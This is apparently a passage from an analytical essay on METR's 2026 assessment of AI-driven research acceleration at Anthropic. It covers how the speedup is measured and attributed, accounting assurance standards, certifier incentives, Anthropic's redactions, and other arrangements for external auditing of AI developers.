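Only one of the 14 metrics, the computing needed to reach a fixed score, directly tracks the pace of progress. Most of the others concern how much research AI does or how well people supervise it. Those metrics might change a lot without progress speeding up if one human task still delays everything else. Chan and colleagues point out that automating that last task could then speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the metrics.

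Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of computing efficiency as only low to moderate, but Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's report. Anthropic may have had a better reason than the rating suggests, because rivals could learn from a breakdown by technique where the gains came from. A single figure for the whole year would reveal much less, and Chan and colleagues note that an industry average would be less sensitive still.

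### Was AI the cause?

Even a perfect measurement of progress would not identify what sped it up, as the arrival of reasoning models showed. One way to look for the cause is to rule out alternatives. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. Another possible cause is hiring, which two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned and one considered the biggest factor, according to dprkay. But Anthropic was already hiring during the baseline period, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if the company added effective researchers faster than before. If it ended up with twice as many as it would have had at the old rate of hiring, then under the equal weights in Cotra's method, algorithmic progress would be 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only 1.2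 times as fast.

The timing of a speedup could also be evidence. If AI is responsible, progress should speed up some months after staff get a better model, since they need time to learn to use it and to train its successor. Progress should also speed up most in the kinds of research where AI helps most. This second test is less clear-cut, because AI helps a great deal with coding, which is also the skill developers can most easily train models to improve.

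METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers that share very uncertain. Applied to the 1.9 figure, an 80% share would mean AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic also redacted part of the case against that view. One Anthropic researcher told METR that their "favored interpretation" was a factor other than AI, but the published report doesn't name it, so readers can't judge whether it could explain a doubling.

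## What can an outside assessor vouch for?

A developer that doesn't want to publish its records can let a trusted outsider read them and report back. Accountants have long done this for company accounts, and their standards now also cover figures such as greenhouse gas emissions. The outsider follows stated procedures and signs a conclusion, called an attestation, on whether a claim is correct.

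ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on claims outside the accounts, offers two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state that the figure has no material error, one large enough to change a reader's decision. Limited assurance takes much less work, often little more than questioning staff and comparing figures, and the accountant says only that nothing suggested a material error. American standards call the two an examination and a review. Both sets of standards also allow agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant carries out a list of checks agreed in advance, reports what each one found and draws no conclusion.

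Here is what an accountant might write, in invented words, about a developer's claim that its engineers contribute 45 times as much code as in 2024:

| Kind of report | What the accountant might write |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the multiple of 45 follows the company's stated definition in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the multiple of 45 departs materially from that definition." |
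| Agreed-upon procedures | "We recounted the code for 40 randomly chosen days. On two of them our count differed from the company's, by less than 1%." |

Anthropic could order any of these reports on its code count once it defined what counts as a contribution. Agreed-upon procedures could also cover many parts of a speedup claim. An accountant could recount the answers to a staff survey, and would have noticed the missing answer that Anthropic counted as a negative. The accountant could also recalculate the slope of AECI scores from the company's files. Readers would still have to decide for themselves what the findings meant for the pace of research.

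### Why nobody could sign off research acceleration yet

Accountants can give assurance only if there are suitable criteria, or rules for measuring the thing in question, and readers can see them too. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different accountants applying them to the same facts would get much the same answer.

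Research acceleration fails that test. METR's estimates from Anthropic's benchmark scores ran from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it assumed task difficulty was distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Two honest accountants could therefore certify very different multiples from the same files.

Companies reporting emissions can use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which specifies what to count and how. A protocol for research acceleration would have to specify the baseline period, the capability index and the date to assign to an unreleased model. It would also need a rule for dividing credit among AI, staff and chips, which would be the hardest part to write.

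Anthropic's threshold comes closest to a set of criteria, since it specifies a baseline and a multiple. But it requires only that AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and plausibility is much harder to test than a count. The company can also meet the threshold by expecting a doubling. Accountants who report on a forecast assess whether the assumptions are a reasonable basis for it and don't promise that it will come true. At most, an accountant could have said on 10 November that Anthropic had reasonable grounds to expect a doubling.

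Even with agreed criteria, an assessor would be unable to confirm some claims. If it could measure the pace of research to within 20%, it could confirm that a developer at 1.2 was below the threshold of 2, but not that a developer at 1.97 was.

### A certificate that everyone can buy

A certifier may profit by withholding what it knows. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Alessandro Lizzeri (1999) studied a single certifier that can see each seller's quality perfectly. It announces a fee and a rule for what it will reveal, and sellers then decide whether to pay. Lizzeri found that the most profitable rule reveals almost nothing, only that the quality is above some minimum.

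Suppose the five developers with speedups from 1.0 to 2.0 can't prove anything themselves, the certifier gives the same certificate to every developer that pays, and readers assume the worst of any developer without one. Readers then estimate a certified developer's speedup at the average, 1.5, and an uncertified developer's at 1.0. Even the slowest developer would pay up to what that extra 0.5 points is worth to it, so the certifier can collect fees worth 2.5 points from the five.

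If the certifier published exact figures instead, the slowest developer would have no reason to pay. With a single fee, the certifier would earn the most by charging the three fastest 0.375 each. Readers would assume the other two were at their average of 1.125, so a certificate showing 1.5 would be worth 0.375. The certifier would earn 1.125 in total, less than half of what it earns from the certificate that all five hold. It therefore prefers that certificate, even though readers learn nothing from it.

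Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Few assessors could compete in AI, because the work requires both technical skill and the companies' trust.

The usual, simpler worry is that paid auditors please whoever pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, some factories instead had auditors assigned to them at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and others rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and their factories went on to pollute less.

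METR took no fee from Anthropic for its assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. METR's money comes from elsewhere, and its *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. But METR can't do this kind of work without access, which only the developer can give. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A central pool of money would not remove that pressure unless the law also required developers to give assessors access.

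Developers want to hire the people who understand frontier research, so outside assessors can have conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Assessors can do little more in such a small field.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out its assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year's work for one person. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. According to a passage of the assessment that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic also supplied measurements from different stages of training, its own analyses of the speedup and forecasts of how a future model would score.

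Brinsa singles out a more modest item, the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. METR could use those dates to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, which matters because dating old and new models differently can make steady progress look faster.

METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for the models that contributed most to the case for acceleration. An accountant giving reasonable assurance would normally want to rerun at least some of those tests. Anthropic probably didn't falsify the scores, but METR's arrangement was a poor way to check. In 2025, METR wrote of an earlier review that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

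Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks about halfway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have covered how the company divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. When a client removes part of a job midway, an accountant needs a good reason to agree, because the client may have foreseen a bad finding. Nothing suggests that happened here, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's own figure for the split, which is 6% for safety in a single week in July.

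According to Brinsa, most of the team estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3, and it was equally tentative in attributing perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI.

METR told its readers that the team was not unanimous. An audit report would have left this out, because an accounting firm signs one opinion and keeps its internal arguments private. The disagreement is also a reason not to treat "about twice" as a measurement, since people who had seen the same files and heard the same interviews came to different conclusions.

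Some of what they heard was anecdotal. According to Brinsa, one researcher recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but that with AI they now tried far more ideas. The staff's estimate that AI made them 12 times as fast came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### What Anthropic blacked out

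Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment without METR's consent. In return, METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. At the top of the page, METR said that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

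A table in the assessment lists the kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some gaps were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Thanks to the table, METR's readers know roughly what is missing, as the buyers do in Milgrom's sales game. They still can't assume the missing evidence is bad for Anthropic, because a company with good news would also want to hide its methods from rivals.

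Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anthropic made the same case to the British Parliament a month later, after Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December (White, 2026), but said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the difficulty of verifying METR's work "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

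Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. That is not quite fair, because if AI is advancing dangerously fast, as Anthropic says it fears, helping rivals to speed up would harm the public as well as Anthropic's profits. But Byrne also pointed out that a reason not to publish material does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. That argument is much harder to answer, because Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR and so evidently believes that some outsiders can keep a secret.

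Each new reader adds some risk. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later searched its public systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A committee of politicians is a more tempting target than METR and has less experience with training data. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few members or advisers read the report in a secure room without taking copies.

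Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get the report, and he praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could cover everything Anthropic knows about its own acceleration, including much that is not in METR's report.

Demanding the assessment could punish the developer that cooperated. A company that had never let METR in would have no assessment to hand over, and other developers would notice. Congress could avoid this by sending the same demand to every frontier developer, including those that had never invited an assessor.

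No outsider seems to have had the job of deciding whether each redaction was necessary. The same problem arose earlier with Anthropic's February report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR explained that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving it out was appropriate. A developer has an obvious reason to redact too much, because revealing a secret would harm it, while the harm from withholding information falls on readers. An independent referee could ask what a rival could do with each passage.

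### How much is a bare verdict worth?

Investors routinely accept an auditor's verdict without seeing the working papers. But they know the accounting rules the auditor applied, and they may be able to sue if the audit was careless. In the US, a regulator also inspects samples of the working papers. METR's readers have no agreed rules for its assessments and no regulator checking its files, so they have to rely mainly on its reputation.

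That reputation is fairly good on this subject. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It published the original review next to an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended the original to readers, so anyone can see what changed after the company responded. Assessors deserve more trust when they have criticised a developer in public and still been invited back than when they have only ever agreed.

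Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a developer has passed some threshold, and that METR gets such questions right 80% of the time. If METR says yes, the reader should put the chance at 80%. If a second, equally accurate team with the same access independently reached the same answer, the chance would rise to 94% (0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²)). In practice it would rise less, because both teams would work from the same benchmark scores. If ten newspapers repeat METR's verdict, the chance stays at 80%, because none of them has seen anything new. Redactions therefore prevent readers from checking the claim themselves and other experts from finding a mistake or strengthening the conclusion.

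The public version still contained enough for Cotra to conclude that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Four days later, the company told investors that it had met the threshold on expectation.

Comparing METR's overall judgment with its published benchmark analysis also gives a rough idea of how much the hidden evidence mattered. The benchmark estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9. After seeing all the evidence, METR still would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. So the hidden evidence seems to have done little to narrow the estimate of the speedup, although METR may have widened its range to allow for misleading benchmarks. METR probably learned more from it about the cause of the speedup and what happens next. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most important sentence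 in the assessment for policy, and Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis behind it.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the case for acceleration is stronger with the redacted evidence than without it. It may be, but METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can be a little more confident in METR's verdict because METR saw the files before reaching it, but they can't assume that all the redacted evidence would have strengthened the case.

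### Other ways to let an outsider in

METR has worked with Anthropic on quite different terms. In its summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) explained that it drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then signed off on the result. METR had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one member of staff and ten business days to test the model. In November, by contrast, METR had sole control of its conclusions but had not tried the newest models. A stronger arrangement would let the assessor test the newest models and keep sole control of what it publishes.

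EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace in its offices, company equipment and the use of internal tools, but kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, responded that access is not enough, because evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. A second team can't repeat METR's November result today, since it would need both the access and the redacted method.

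Assessors working inside the company could watch the pace of research month by month, whereas METR's assessment covers a single autumn. They might also notice if a metric stopped matching the staff's daily work. But an assessor who shares an office with the staff for a year may come to see things as they do, which is why the law requires listed companies to rotate their audit partners.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) makes a more general proposal, with four assurance levels for AI developers. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's assessment of Anthropic would rank low on this scale despite its unusual access,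 because it lasted eleven weeks and depended on the company's records.

These levels describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked a claim, so they resemble the distinction between reasonable and limited assurance more than a protocol for measuring research. They apply to safety and security claims. They could cover a speedup if a safety claim depended on it, as Anthropic's August claim to be below its threshold did, but the auditor would still need a definition of the speedup.

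Governments could also receive the evidence in confidence. A 2025 California law requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The state can keep those summaries from the public. Developers might mention research acceleration in them, but the law doesn't require them to give a figure for it.

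In other cases assessors get access only if the company agrees. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A company may have a good reason to decline, but if it can choose its assessor each time, it can avoid the one it expects to be harshest. Readers who hear only from the assessors a company accepted will get too favourable a picture, even if every assessor is honest.

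Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House. The auditors' announced tasks concern safety teams and internal controls, not the speed of research.

| Arrangement | Who controls what the public reads | Does it cover research acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment, August to October 2026 | METR, except for Anthropic's redactions | Yes |
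| METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | METR and Anthropic jointly | Only the model's ability to do AI research |
| METR staff in Anthropic's offices | METR, except for Anthropic's redactions of certain findings | It could |
| Brundage and co-authors' assurance levels | Depends on the audit | Only where a safety claim depends on it |
| Reports to California | The state, which can keep them confidential | Only if the developer's risk assessment mentions it |
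| Auditors under the White House accord | Not announced | Not among the announced tasks |

The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are also not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, the companies and their auditors will have to decide for themselves what counts as a pass. That is manageable for a question such as whether a safety team exists. If the companies later ask the same auditors to certify a research speedup, someone will first have to write a protocol like the one accountants use for emissions, because none exists for research.
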